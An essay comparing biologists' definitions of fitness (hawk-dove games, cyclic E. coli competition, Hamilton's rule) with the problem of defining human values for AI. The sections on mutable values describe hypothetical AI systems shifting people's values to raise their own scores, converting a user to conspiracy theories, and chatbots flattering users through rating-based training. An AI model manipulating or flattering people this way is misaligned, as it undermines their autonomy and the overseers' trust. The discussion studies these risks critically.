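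André Ariew and Richard Lewontin argued in 2004 that no single definition of fitness fits every kind of population dynamics. *Measured, modeled, and causal conceptions of fitness* explains why this need not make fitness a matter of taste. The research question only selects one of several objective quantities, and practical limits such as data and computing power only affect how well the researcher can estimate it. For example, one type may do best while a population is expanding and another once the habitat is full, so which type is fitter depends on which situation the researcher is asking about.

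The same paper notes that a researcher who chooses how long a period to study also chooses a range of environments, since a hundred years will usually include weather that a single year does not. The researcher's question therefore determines which contexts to average over, but how often each one occurs is a fact about the world.

### Long fur, short fur and rules with an "if"

The alignment researcher Kaj Sotala draws a different lesson from changing environments. Selection favours long fur in a cold climate, then short fur if the climate warms. Biologists describe both changes as the spread of fitter animals, but the second undoes the first. Sotala concludes that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait in a particular environment, and that evolution has no constant objective called fitness.

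He supports this with the example of a breeder who likes pale moths and lets only the palest ones reproduce. The gene variant for pale wings leaves more copies, so it has the higher fitness. But it would be strange to say the breeder is selecting for fitness when the breeder wants pale moths. The equations stay the same if the breeder is replaced with birds that eat the dark moths.

One can reply that selection favoured the conditional strategy "long fur if cold, short fur if warm" throughout. An animal that follows this rule does well before and after the climate changes. In principle, one could extend the rule to every possible environment to get an enormous list of instructions for leaving descendants. On this view, "selection for fitness" is just a short name for that list.

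However, selection maintains a conditional strategy only if the different conditions keep coming back. During ten thousand years of unbroken cold, an animal that always grows long fur does just as well as one that follows the conditional rule, and may do slightly better because it doesn't need to sense the temperature. Meanwhile, mutations can ruin the unused half of the rule without harming the animals that carry them.

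Sotala is therefore right that selection produces a collection of traits suited to the conditions that ancestors actually met. But the objection does little to weaken fitness as a definition. A short rule, "count the surviving descendants", underlies the long list of instructions. The rule is the same in both climates, and it also gives an answer for a climate that no animal has experienced.

### Values that depend on conditions

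People's values may also be conditional. Suppose Ivo grew up in a town under siege, where a careless remark to an outsider could get a neighbour killed, and his cousin Mara grew up in a quiet suburb. Ivo thinks people should support their group in public and keep their criticisms private, while Mara thinks a group that cannot bear open criticism does not deserve support. Both may be following the same rule, "weigh group cohesion more if raised in danger", and seem to have different values because their histories differ. In the same way, a long-furred animal and its short-furred cousin may have the same genes for growing fur.

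The rule implies that Mara would have thought much as Ivo does if she had grown up in his town, so it does more than redescribe their disagreement. Researchers could test this by comparing people from similar families who grew up on either side of a front line. If the two groups did not differ, the rule would be wrong. Conditional values could remove much of the objection from heterogeneity.

But more than one rule can fit the same people. "Weigh group cohesion more if raised in danger" and "weigh group cohesion more if in danger now" give the same result for everyone who has stayed in one place. Suppose Ivo moves to Mara's suburb at thirty and still disapproves of public criticism. Under the first rule, this is what he values, while under the second he is applying a wartime habit in peacetime, and an AI might help him by pointing out that the danger has passed. A biologist can settle a similar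 question about the animals in the unbroken cold by moving some of them somewhere warm and looking at their fur. But Ivo has already moved, and as with Anna's smoking, watching him for longer would not show whether his attitude is a value or a mistake.

There is also a risk of adding too many conditions. With enough of them, one can write a rule that fits anybody, even if it has to assign different values to Mondays and Tuesdays. Such a list gives no guidance in situations it doesn't cover, and AI is likely to produce many new situations. Counting descendants explains the fur instructions and extends them to new conditions. Doing the same for values would require a short rule that explains why danger should affect how much weight Ivo gives to cohesion, and why the day of the week should not.

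### Where the weights could come from

Conditional values specify what an AI should do in each context, but some decisions cover many contexts at once. Suppose Mara asks an AI to choose between two sets of rules for a village council, which will meet in calm years and in dangerous ones. By her values, the cautious rules rate 2 every year, while the bold rules rate 3.5 in a calm year and 1 in a dangerous year. If the two kinds of year are equally likely, the bold rules have the higher arithmetic mean (2.25 against 2), but the cautious rules have the higher geometric mean (2 against about 1.87).

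Plants reproduce, so their numbers multiply from year to year, and this determines how to average their fitness. It is unclear whether anything multiplies in the council's case, since a good year does not produce more councils that each go through the next year.

Unlike a count of a plant's offspring, the ratings also lack a natural zero. Mara could just as well have started her scale ten points higher, rating the cautious rules 12 and the bold ones 13.5 or 11. The bold rules would still have the higher arithmetic mean, but they would now have the higher geometric mean too, at about 12.2 against 12, even though her opinion of the rules had not changed. Anyone who wants to use the geometric mean for values first has to say what counts as zero.

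People who score options by hand know how much freedom they have in combining the scores. In *Weighted factor models*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant notes that the geometric mean penalises low scores more heavily and that taking logarithms of the scores has the same effect. The discussion also includes the remark that "you can always rejig your weights" to favour or penalise a particular estimate. A botanist who adjusted the weights this way when averaging a plant's fitness over good and bad years would soon make a bad forecast.

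Sometimes what a person values does settle which average to use. If the ratings stood for the yearly growth of savings that Mara reinvests, the yearly figures would multiply, and the geometric mean would show which plan leaves her richer in the long run. If they stood for hours spent with her children, the hours would add up, and the arithmetic mean would be right for comparing totals. But a council's rules affect safety, honesty and friendship together, and it is hard to say whether a year of distrust lowers later years by a fixed amount or by a proportion. This is partly an empirical question. If distrust makes people less willing to cooperate the next year, and that causes more distrust, then something like compounding is happening.

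Weights for the contexts seem easier to find, since one could count how often each context occurs, as the botanist counts good years. But people often care about rare situations far more than their frequency would suggest. Mara may judge a friendship mainly by what her friend did on the one night Mara needed help. Frequencies are also a dangerous basis for a target, because a powerful AI might change how often people face danger, whereas the botanist cannot change the weather. The AI could raise its score by making the contexts in which it does well more common.

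An AI could also take its weights from the person's own brain. Sotala argues in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that the usual concept of preference is not enough to define human values, and proposes that values are mental representations that encode the brain's value function. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward will follow from a situation. A brain that has learned such estimates has in effect already averaged over many contexts. But Ivo's brain learned many of its estimates during a siege. If the AI used them uncorrected, the weight it gave to cohesion in the suburb would depend on the siege, and correcting them requires some other standard. *Grounding value learning in evolutionary psychology* looks for that standard in evolutionary theory, which would ideally also explain when people are wrong about their values because their circumstances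 have become unfamiliar.

The biologists chose a measure to suit their question, and an AI might choose one to suit its task. A system that plans Mara's retirement can average over decades, and one that handles emergency calls can give most of the weight to the worst nights. This should work well for narrow systems. Biologists with different questions can use different measures without reconciling them, but a general-purpose AI would face both kinds of task and would have to compare them when they compete for the same money.

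The invasion criterion might even have a counterpart for values. One could call a weighting correct if a person who holds it would keep it after seriously trying the alternatives. This would rule out weights that Mara would drop after living with them for a week, but not those of a fanatic, who may keep them after trying every alternative because the fanatic has learned to see each one as a temptation. Resistance to invasion is enough for a biologist because the biologist's question was which type would last.

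## Hawks and doves: when fitness or value depends on what others do

Whether type A or type B did better in the botanist's field depended on the weather, which plants cannot change. For many organisms, though, fitness depends most on the other members of their own population. For example, a mother gains by having sons when males are scarce, but she gains less as more mothers do the same. Biologists call fitness frequency-dependent when it changes with how common each type is.

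The standard model of fitness that depends on what others do is the hawk-dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973. The names stand for two ways of behaving within one species. Suppose two animals meet over food worth 2 units of fitness. A hawk always fights for it, and a dove never does. Two doves share the food and get 1 each, while a hawk that meets a dove takes all of it. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the food or suffering an injury that lowers its fitness by 4, so on average each gets (2 − 4) / 2 = −1.

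| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A hawk gets | −1 | 2 |
| A dove gets | 0 | 1 |

These payoffs add to the offspring an animal would have had without the contest, so −1 means one fewer than usual.

### Why selection can make a population worse off

Let p be the share of hawks, and suppose the animals meet at random. The average payoffs are

Hawk: p × (−1) + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − 3p

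Dove: p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p

If only 1% of the animals are hawks, a hawk gets 1.97 on average and a dove gets 0.99, so hawks spread. If 90% are hawks, they mostly injure one another and get −0.7 on average, while doves get 0.1, so doves spread. If p is the fraction of hawks, the average payoffs are equal when 2 − 3p = 1 − p, which happens when half the animals are hawks.

The usual formula for such changes is the replicator equation, which *Evolutionary dynamics of N-person Hawk-Dove games* applies to larger groups. With two animals per contest and these payoffs, the hawks' share of the population, p, changes at the rate p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). This rate is positive when p is below one half and negative when p is above it, so the population returns to an even mix after any small disturbance.

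The average payoff for the whole population is

p(2 − 3p) + (1 − p)(1 − p) = 1 − 2p²

The average payoff is about 1 when there are almost no hawks and 0.5 when half the population are hawks. Selection that starts from nearly all doves therefore halves the average payoff, even though it favours the type that is doing better at every step. *learnPopGen*, a software package for teaching population genetics, includes the game to show that a population of doves has the highest average fitness but hawks can easily invade it.

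*How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* (Svensson and Connallon, 2018) splits such a change into two parts. When 10% of the animals are hawks, a hawk gets 1.7 and a dove 0.9. Hawks are therefore spreading, which by itself would raise the average at a rate of about 0.058. But each extra hawk also lowers the payoff to hawks and doves alike, which reduces the average at a rate of about 0.086. Together, the two parts lower the average at a rate of about 0.029. The first part can never be negative, and it would be the only part if payoffs did not depend on the mix of hawks and doves.

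The geneticist Sewall Wright was the first to see that selection need not maximise average fitness. The belief that evolution works for the good of the species is still common, and Rohr and Loeuille (2022) suggest that it persists partly because many models omit frequency dependence. *The impact of random frequency-dependent mutations on the average population fitness* describes a real case in ϕ6, a virus that infects bacteria. When several viruses share a host cell, a rare "defector" strain does better than the residents, but average fitness is lower once the defectors take over.

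Selection has no general tendency to make things worse, either. In a population that starts with 90% hawks, it raises the average payoff from −0.62 to 0.5. Svensson and Connallon add that a fall in average fitness need not last, because crowding eventually brings a surviving population to the point where births balance deaths, whatever its mix of types. A mixed population can even grow twice as large as a population of either type alone if the two types use completely different resources.

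Biologists keep the concept of fitness in all these cases by defining it as a function of both the type and the state of the population. "Hawks are fitter than doves" is incomplete without p, just as "A is fitter than B" was incomplete without the weather. Once p is given, the comparison is definite. At 49% hawks, a hawk gets 0.53 and a dove gets 0.51, so hawks are fitter. Biologists also ask which population states would last, instead of looking for a maximum. This extends the invasion criterion, which tests whether a rare mutant can displace an established type.

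### Bacteria that displace one another in a cycle

Hawks and doves at least settle into a stable mix. In 2002 the biologist Benjamin Kerr and his colleagues published an experiment on three strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Whether these strains settle into a stable mix depends on their surroundings. One strain makes a toxin, one resists it, and one is sensitive to it. Producers kill sensitive bacteria. Sensitive bacteria outgrow resistant ones, because resistance damages the proteins a cell uses to take in nutrients. Resistant bacteria outgrow producers, because making the toxin slows the producers' growth. Each strain therefore beats one rival and loses to the other, as in rock, paper, scissors.

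To measure relative fitness, the team grew two strains together for 24 hours and compared the logarithms of their growth. In liquid, the resistant strain scored 1.91 against producers and 0.59 against sensitive bacteria. It is fitter than the producers but less fit than the sensitive strain, which the producers kill, so the three strains cannot be ranked by fitness.

The team then put all three strains into three environments and moved a sample to fresh food every day for a week, or about 66 generations. On undisturbed plates, where bacteria met only their neighbours, all three strains survived. Patches of resistant bacteria spread into areas held by producers, while producers spread into areas held by sensitive bacteria. In shaken flasks, the sensitive strain and then the producers fell too low to detect, leaving the resistant strain. The same happened on plates where the team mixed the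 bacteria at each transfer. So "the state of the population" has to include which bacteria are neighbours as well as how common each strain is.

The same displacements occur inside living animals. When mice carrying different strains shared a cage, producers tended to replace sensitive bacteria in the gut, resistant bacteria tended to replace producers, and sensitive bacteria tended to replace resistant ones. But such a cycle does not guarantee that all three strains survive. *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions* (Liao, Miano and colleagues, 2020) describes three engineered strains that each poisoned one of the others. The strain with the weakest poison usually took over, because its strongest rival quickly wiped out the only strain that could kill it. The weakest-poison strain still won when the researchers reversed which strain poisoned which.

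Kuhn, Junier and colleagues (2023), in *Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains*, returned to producer, resistant and sensitive bacteria, keeping them for two weeks in small chambers with flowing food. Each strain met the conditions for a rock-paper-scissors circle, yet no clear cycles appeared. With one food, producers made up over 80% of the bacteria after the first day, and with another they never passed 10%. Such circles also seem to be rare. *Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities* reports that in experimental communities where strong competitors coexist, at most 0.3% of species trios form one. Kerr's bacteria are therefore a poor guide to the average population, but a single case is enough to refute the idea that types can always be ranked by fitness.

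### Values that depend on other people

A man who wants the largest house in his street wants something that depends on his neighbours' houses. If everyone in the street adds a floor, they all pay for building work but nobody's rank changes, so they end up worse off, much as the doves did. In other cases, people value doing something more when others do it too. People wear black to a funeral because the other mourners do, and a woman may gladly take her turn at cleaning a shared staircase as long as her neighbours take theirs.

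If she moves to a building where nobody cleans, she may stop cleaning without having lost her sense of duty. The biologists' solution works well here because, as with Ivo and Mara, a single rule, "clean if most others do", gives a definite answer in each building.

Deciding between whole states is harder. Suppose a thousand market traders buy from one another in random pairs, and each either haggles or charges fixed prices. Two hagglers enjoy their deal, which is worth 4 to each of them. Two fixed-price traders save time, which is worth 6 to each. A mismatched pair fail to agree and get nothing. If h is the share of hagglers, haggling brings 4h on average and fixed prices bring 6(1 − h), and the two are equal when 60% of the traders haggle. If more than 60% haggle, haggling brings more and spreads to everyone, and if fewer do, fixed prices take over. Both outcomes are stable, because a trader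 who switches alone gets nothing.

If those numbers captured everything the traders cared about, an AI could recommend fixed prices, since 6 is more than 4. But people often come to admire what they practise. After a generation of haggling, the traders may see a good bargain as a form of friendship and a fixed price as cold, whereas after a generation of fixed prices they may see haggling as a polite way to cheat. Each group would then rate its own market higher, and the two groups would no longer share the scale on which 6 was better than 4.

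We can't use stability to decide which market's values an AI should serve, because both markets are stable, and so are many cruel customs that punish dissenters. The AI could serve the values of whichever market exists. This seems right for an assistant that helps one trader price carpets, and it leaves the market's customs to the people who live with them. It is less attractive as a general principle, because the AI would permanently serve opposite values in a market that began with 61% hagglers and one that began with 59%.

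Another possibility is to ask people who have lived under both customs. They are better informed, but switching customs may have changed their values as well as their knowledge. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* raises this puzzle about someone deciding whether to emigrate or adopt a child. People normally choose by what they value, but this choice will affect what they value later, so they first have to decide which values to use. An AI advising the whole market has this problem with every trader, and then has to decide how to combine their answers.

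### When the AI moves the population

Now suppose that 550 of the thousand traders haggle. If nobody intervenes, the market will drift to fixed prices. But if an AI assistant persuades another 60 to haggle, the market passes the tipping point and everyone ends up haggling. An assistant whose goal is to give the traders what they want can succeed either way, because the traders come to want whichever system they have. If hagglers are easier to please, the assistant has a reason to persuade those 60.

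Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment on LessWrong, calls this the mutable values problem. He imagines a very capable AI whose goal is to follow human values. As it studies people, it learns that their values come partly from their genes and partly from their upbringing and culture, and that its own actions are now part of that culture. Its goal therefore leaves it some freedom to choose what people will value.

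The AI's goal is to follow human values wherever they lead, and that goal stays the same when the values change. Similarly, someone who aims to wear the latest fashion can replace a whole wardrobe without changing that aim. According to a standard argument, an intelligent agent will protect its goals. For example, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, because he does not want people to die. But an AI that protected its goal of following human values would not thereby keep those values from changing. In a later post, Dearnaley compares the arrangement to a self-driving car that steers by a weathervane on its own front end.

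Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, had already studied a related danger, that a machine with some values will try to manipulate how it learns others. Armstrong reports a full solution for machines that assign probabilities to different possible sets of values. This would remove a motive for manipulation, but an assistant without that motive may still change the traders' minds when it advises them.

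The obvious remedy is to forbid an AI to alter people's values at all. Dearnaley thinks this could work for crude methods such as terror, addiction and lies, which visibly damage their victims. It works less well for upbringing, because there is no neutral way to raise a child. Developers could instead freeze values as they stood just before advanced AI arrived, but people then would have hardly any considered views on later technologies, and the freeze would preserve their prejudices too. Averaging values over a long period only slows the drift. CEV requires forecasting how people's values would develop, and Dearnaley argues that culture, like the weather, becomes unpredictable beyond a fairly short time. Genetic engineering and brain implants would widen the range of possible values much further. Dearnaley tentatively proposes anchoring values to human evolution.

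A reader of the later post objected that Dearnaley had conflated two kinds of change. The reader argued that people should revise their views about means as they learn more facts, but that a change in their basic ends is almost always bad, so a well-aligned AI would immediately lock those ends in place. Dearnaley replied that people could not reliably sort their own values into means and ends. The example of the traders supports this reply. A haggler who says that bargaining is a form of friendship may value it as a way to make friends or for its own sake, and may never have had to ask which.

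### Eight ways to choose whose judgement counts

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the problem mathematically. In ordinary reinforcement learning, one fixed reward function scores every action. In the paper's model, the score also depends on the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can change.

In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob at first rates each showing at −100, but the first one turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at 100. If the AI adds up the ratings Bob holds at the time of each showing, the total is −100 after the first showing and positive from the third onward. The original Bob would want the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he later became a believer, while the converted Bob would want it always to show them.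 Carroll and colleagues call such a situation normatively ambiguous because no course of action is best by both sets of ratings.

They compare eight objectives that an AI could pursue in such situations, and find a flaw in each.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It pays to convert Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
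| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Early views become locked in, even if the later person is miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The one the person would have had without the AI | The AI cannot help people to improve on that path, and may still push them off it |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
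| Myopic reward | The person's at the present step only | Quick forms of influence, such as clickbait, still pay |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer picks as correct | The designer has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | Every one the person could come to have | Often only inaction satisfies them all |

Carroll and colleagues liken the real-time objective to recommender systems that maximise clicks over time, and the final objective to the usual way of training chatbots, which uses people's ratings of finished answers. Training on these ratings may help explain why chatbots flatter their users. Carroll and colleagues class CEV as a privileged reward.

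ParetoUD, their own proposal, allows an AI to influence someone only if every version of that person would be at least as well off, by that version's own standards, as if the AI had done nothing. This safeguard is sensible, but it doesn't help Bob or the traders, because in both cases any change makes things worse by somebody's standards.

The examples are deliberately tiny. They prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. They also reveal a problem that larger models would not remove. Carroll and colleagues point out that the story can change while all the numbers stay the same. Suppose Bob is a boy who hates piano practice, and one unpleasant lesson will turn him into someone who loves it. The ratings could be exactly the same, yet many people would want the AI to go ahead. A rule based only on the ratings therefore can't permit the piano lesson while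 forbidding the conspiracy theories.

Something else has to separate the two cases. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* calls it legitimacy, and proposes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Honest argument and free consent are plausible signs of a legitimate change, but deciding which changes are legitimate is itself a value judgement. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a single best objective. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose preferences are changing, even without a general theory of how to do it, and an AI might likewise make acceptable trade-offs.

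### Organisms that change their own conditions

Organisms can change the environment that selects them, much as an AI can change the people it serves. A beaver's dam creates a pond, where selection favours beavers that swim well. *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks, adaptive dynamics and evolutionary rescue theory* (2012) describes the general loop, in which the environment acts on organisms' traits and those traits affect the environment. The toxin-producing bacteria also change their environment, by poisoning the place where they and their rivals live. Kuhn and colleagues tracked the toxin alongside the three strains in simulations, and the amount of toxin that stayed in the system was a good predictor of which strain would win.

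AI developers can copy this method to measure the assistant's influence, which would let them limit it. They can include the assistant in their model of the market, run the model with and without it, and see whether it moves the traders from one custom to the other. Carroll and colleagues define influence in much this way, by comparing how someone's preferences develop to how they would have developed if the AI had done nothing.

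The method does not specify which influences to limit. A dam changes which beavers leave the most descendants, but biologists still count descendants the same way, regardless of how the beavers came to have them. The rule "give people what they want" is just as durable, because it applies to everyone and has an answer in every state of the market. But an AI can raise its score under this rule by changing the traders as easily as by changing what it does for them.

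The comparison with doing nothing also becomes harder as AI spreads. Developers of one assistant in one market could compare that market with a similar one that has no assistant. Dearnaley doubts that anyone could work out what people would value in a society that had everything advanced AI makes possible except the AI. Even chess programs, which only play chess, have changed how people feel about the game.

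## Helping relatives: how inclusive fitness counts effects on others

Hawks lower the payoffs of the animals they meet, but many animals help a neighbour have more offspring while reducing their own number. *Inclusive fitness and kin selection* gives the example of a pied flycatcher helping to drive an owl away from a neighbour's nest. The flycatcher takes a risk without making its own chicks any safer. Worker honey bees help others but never breed, so counting their own offspring cannot explain why selection has maintained this behaviour.

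The biologist W. D. Hamilton published an answer in 1964. An animal's number of offspring depends partly on how its neighbours treat it, so calculating that number means averaging over all the neighbours it might have. *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* explains that this requires knowing how common each gene variant is. Hamilton instead counted the animal's effects on its neighbours.

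### Hamilton's definition

Suppose two sister birds nest side by side, and either could raise four chicks alone. Each gives up one chick of her own to help feed the other's brood, and this help lets the other raise three more. Each sister therefore raises 4 − 1 + 3 = 6 chicks. Hamilton's definition, which Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, quote at length, begins with an individual's own offspring, "first stripped and then augmented". For the elder sister, it works like this:

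1. Count the chicks she raises, which gives 6.
2. Take away the 3 that she owes to her sister's help. This leaves 3, the number she would have raised alone minus the one she gave up.
3. Add her effects on others, each multiplied by relatedness. Her sister raised 3 extra chicks because of her, and full sisters have a relatedness of one half, so this adds 1.5.

Her inclusive fitness is 4.5. If she had kept her food for her own brood, she would have raised 7 chicks with her sister's help, and her inclusive fitness would have been 7 − 3 + 0 = 4. Helping therefore raises her inclusive fitness by 0.5, and the gain is the same if her sister does not help her.

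According to Wild and West, Hamilton's second step removes only the effects of having unusual neighbours and keeps the help that an average member of the population gets. The step is easy to misread as removing every offspring that owed anything to others. Wild and West discuss a father who can save only one of two drowning children, one he raised with help from others and one he raised alone. Under the misreading, he should save the child he raised alone, which is absurd. Under the correct reading, both children count equally. For the sisters, the step removes all the help because helping is new in their population and the average bird gets none.

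The same misreading gives a termite queen an inclusive fitness of zero, because she cannot breed without workers. Wild and West instead ask what would change if the queen and a worker swapped roles. If the breeder produces f offspring and the two are related by one half, the queen would lose f offspring by swapping and gain only f/2 by helping, so she does better as queen.

### Counting a chick twice

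The three extra chicks in the elder sister's nest exist because the younger sister helped, so they already count toward the younger sister's inclusive fitness, at half weight. If they also counted in full toward the elder's, each chick would be counted one and a half times.

This mistake can reverse a prediction. Suppose a helper gives up one chick as before, but the help produces only 1.5 extra chicks, and the gene variant for helping is rare. A helper's full sister has an even chance of carrying the variant too, so a helper receives 0.75 of a chick on average and gives up one. Helpers therefore raise 3.75 chicks on average while other birds raise 4, and the variant declines. Hamilton's method also gives 4 − 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 3.75. Skipping the second step gives 3.75 + 0.75 = 4.5, which would wrongly imply that helping will spread.

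Fromhage and Jennions (2018) nevertheless argue in *The Strategic Reference Gene* that organisms evolve to maximise the larger total, which they call "folk inclusive fitness". They avoid the bad forecast by asking how the total would change if one animal alone behaved differently. With the original figures and a younger sister who helps whatever the elder does, the elder's folk total is 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 if she helps and 7 if she does not. The difference is again half a chick, because both totals include the three chicks she receives. Wild and West reply that the folk total gives the right answer here only because two errors cancel.

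Both sides' arithmetic is correct. Skipping the second step is harmless when comparing two acts by the same animal with everyone else's behaviour held fixed, but it distorts comparisons between helpers and non-helpers, because helpers more often have helpful sisters.

### Hamilton's rule

The chicks that a bird would have raised alone are in her account whether she helps or not, so they make no difference to the comparison. If helping costs her c offspring and gives a relative b more, and their relatedness is r, selection favours helping when

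rb > c

This is Hamilton's rule. For the sisters, r is 0.5, b is 3 and c is 1, so rb is 1.5 and helping has an advantage of 0.5. For first cousins, r is one eighth and rb is only 0.375, so selection opposes the same act. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane famously remarked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins, which are the numbers at which the rule's gain equals its loss.

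The same rule follows from counting only each individual's own offspring. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, show this for simple asexual organisms that interact in pairs. Let p be the share of helpers in the population. A helper's partner is also a helper with probability r + (1 − r)p, and a non-helper's partner is a helper with probability (1 − r)p. Helpers are therefore more likely than non-helpers to receive b, by a margin of r, but they always lose c, so their advantage is rb − c.

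In this derivation, relatedness enters the rule because it makes helpers more likely to meet other helpers. The share p cancels out, so helping has the same advantage whether helpers are rare or common.

### When both sisters help

The derivation assumed that the effects add up, so that one sister's help is worth three chicks whatever the other sister does. Biologists call this additivity, and it often fails. *The inclusive fitness controversy* (Birch, 2017) describes an animal that gives away its own position when it calls to warn its neighbours of a predator, and then benefits less from their warnings.

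Suppose that when both sisters help, both nests stand unguarded for part of the day, and each sister raises 0.8 fewer chicks than the sum predicts. A helper now gets −1 when her partner does not help and −1 + 3 − 0.8 = 1.2 when her partner does. With r = 0.5, her partner is a helper with probability 0.5 + 0.5p. The average gains over raising chicks alone are

Helper: −1 + 2.2 × (0.5 + 0.5p) = 0.1 + 1.1p

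Non-helper: 3 × 0.5p = 1.5p

Advantage of helping: 0.1 − 0.4p

In general, if d is the extra effect when both partners help, the advantage is rb − c + d[r + (1 − r)p].

| Share of helpers | Helper's gain | Non-helper's gain | Advantage of helping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost none | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 25% | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 | −0.1 |
| Almost all | 1.2 | 1.5 | −0.3 |

Selection favours helping when helpers make up less than a quarter of the population and not helping when they make up more, so the mix is stable at a quarter, like the mix of hawks and doves. The birds would do much better if they all helped, but selection does not lead to that outcome.

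The missing 0.8 is also a problem for Hamilton's accounting. When both sisters help, the elder raises 5.2 chicks. Without her sister's help she would have raised 3, so that help is worth 2.2 to her. If she had not helped, she would have raised 7, so her own helping costs her 1.8. But adding 2.2 to the 4 chicks she could raise alone and subtracting 1.8 gives 4.4 instead of 5.2. The two acts jointly caused the loss of 0.8, and this sum subtracts it twice, once for each act. Hamilton's instruction to remove what is due to others includes no rule for dividing a joint effect.

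### A rule that always holds

In a 2010 article in *Nature*, Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson questioned whether inclusive fitness explains much about social behaviour, and argued that the theory applies only to a limited set of cases. The article caused a particular stir because Wilson had once been one of the theory's main supporters. According to *Evaluating inclusive fitness* (Woodford, 2019), 137 biologists signed one of the critical replies, which called inclusive fitness "as general as the genetical theory of natural selection itself".

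Both claims can be true because the two sides define cost and benefit differently. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* describes both methods. The first compares what happens if an animal helps with what would have happened if it had not. Under this definition, the rule holds only if the effect of one animal's help does not depend on what the others do. The second method, regression, finds the straight-line formula that best predicts how many offspring each animal had from whether it helped and whether its partner did. The slopes in this formula are used as the cost and the benefit, and Hamilton's rule then always holds.

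With the sisters, the regression cost is about 1.27 when helpers are very rare, 1.33 when they are a quarter of the population and 1.53 when nearly every bird helps. The benefit at the same frequencies falls from 2.73 to 2.67 to 2.47. When a quarter of the birds help, half of 2.67 equals 1.33, as the rule requires. The cost and benefit change with the share of helpers, even though each bird's help works the same way throughout.

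Allen, Nowak and Wilson (2013), in *Limitations of inclusive fitness*, object that this method predicts nothing, since a biologist must know which type increased before fitting the line. They add that the slopes can misdescribe what happened. In one example, a jealous animal seeks out a successful one and attacks it. The victim's fitness falls from 5 to 4 and the attacker's from 1 to 0. The victim remains fitter than average, so having a jealous partner is associated with high fitness, and the regression classes the attack as costly cooperation.

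Birch accepts these criticisms. He compares the general rule to the statement that a candidate wins a US presidential election if and only if the candidate gets more than 269 electoral votes. That is always true, but nobody could use it to forecast the winner. He still finds the rule useful for sorting explanations and knowing what to look for. If a trait lowers its bearer's lifetime reproduction and spreads anyway, either relatives benefit or something other than selection is causing the spread.

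In 2025 the economist Matthijs van Veelen, in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, showed that the regression method yields a whole family of rules, one for each formula that a biologist might fit. All of them always get the direction of selection right, so being always right is no reason to prefer Hamilton's version. Van Veelen's criterion is whether the formula fits the way that help actually works, and one sign of a good fit is that its costs and benefits stay constant as the population changes. For the sisters, the rule with an extra term passes:

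0.5 × 3 + (0.5 + 0.5p) × (−0.8) > 1

The constants 3, −0.8 and 1 are the same at every share of helpers. This method concedes something to each side of the 2010 debate in *Nature*, since it keeps relatedness but gives up the single rule. Allen, in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, welcomes the added realism but notes that this method, too, starts from a known outcome. That is less of a drawback here than it was for the shifting slopes, because a biologist who had measured the three constants in one generation, and had reason to think they would last, could forecast that helpers would settle at a quarter of the population.

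### Whether organisms maximise inclusive fitness

Hamilton's rule describes which gene variants spread. Many biologists also hold that selection produces organisms that behave as if they were trying to maximise their inclusive fitness, and Alan Grafen has given mathematical arguments for this. Iritani and West, in *Using inclusive fitness and eco-evolutionary theory to model cultural evolution*, give two reasons why inclusive fitness is the right quantity for organisms to maximise: selection favours genes that increase it, and it depends only on the organism's own traits. A bird's number of chicks, by contrast, also depends on whether her sister helps.

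*Inclusive fitness and kin selection* disputes that second reason. A bird may control whether she helps, but she does not control relatedness, which is a statistic about who meets whom in the population. If her choice did affect how often she met helpers, it would also affect how much help she received, so her own number of chicks would be under her control as well.

Okasha and Martens test the claim with imaginary rational players, each trying to maximise its own payoff plus r times its partner's. When effects simply add together, these players help exactly when selection favours helping. The total they maximise includes the partner's whole payoff, so it counts some offspring twice, but this is harmless for the same reason as in the elder sister's case. Once the −0.8 is included, the players' choices no longer match the result of selection. Two such players would each help about 42% of the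 time, while selection leaves a population with 25% helpers. Okasha and Martens found another formula that gives 25%, but they doubt that either formula will work in every model.

The 25% figure assumes that each bird is born either a helper or a non-helper. Suppose instead that every bird helps with some probability q, and that mutants have a slightly higher or lower q. The advantage of helping a little more often is then 0.5 − 1.2q, which reaches zero when q is about 42%, the same level the rational players reach. Grafen found a similar contrast in 1979 for the hawk-dove game between relatives. Multiplying the partner's payoff by relatedness gave the right answer, but only when each animal mixed the two behaviours rather than always playing hawk or always playing dove.

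Birch thinks that small mutations are the important case. If a mutant helps 1% more often than usual, the chance that two mutants' extra help coincides is only 1% of 1%, so such joint effects hardly matter. If, as Hamilton believed, complex traits are built from many such small changes, inclusive fitness supplies a fixed standard for what counts as an improvement, even as selection shifts from how an animal feeds itself to how it treats its kin. Chance, unstable environments and the details of inheritance can all stop organisms from reaching the maximum, so Birch treats maximisation as a conjecture to test in each population. Allen and colleagues reject any universal design principle.

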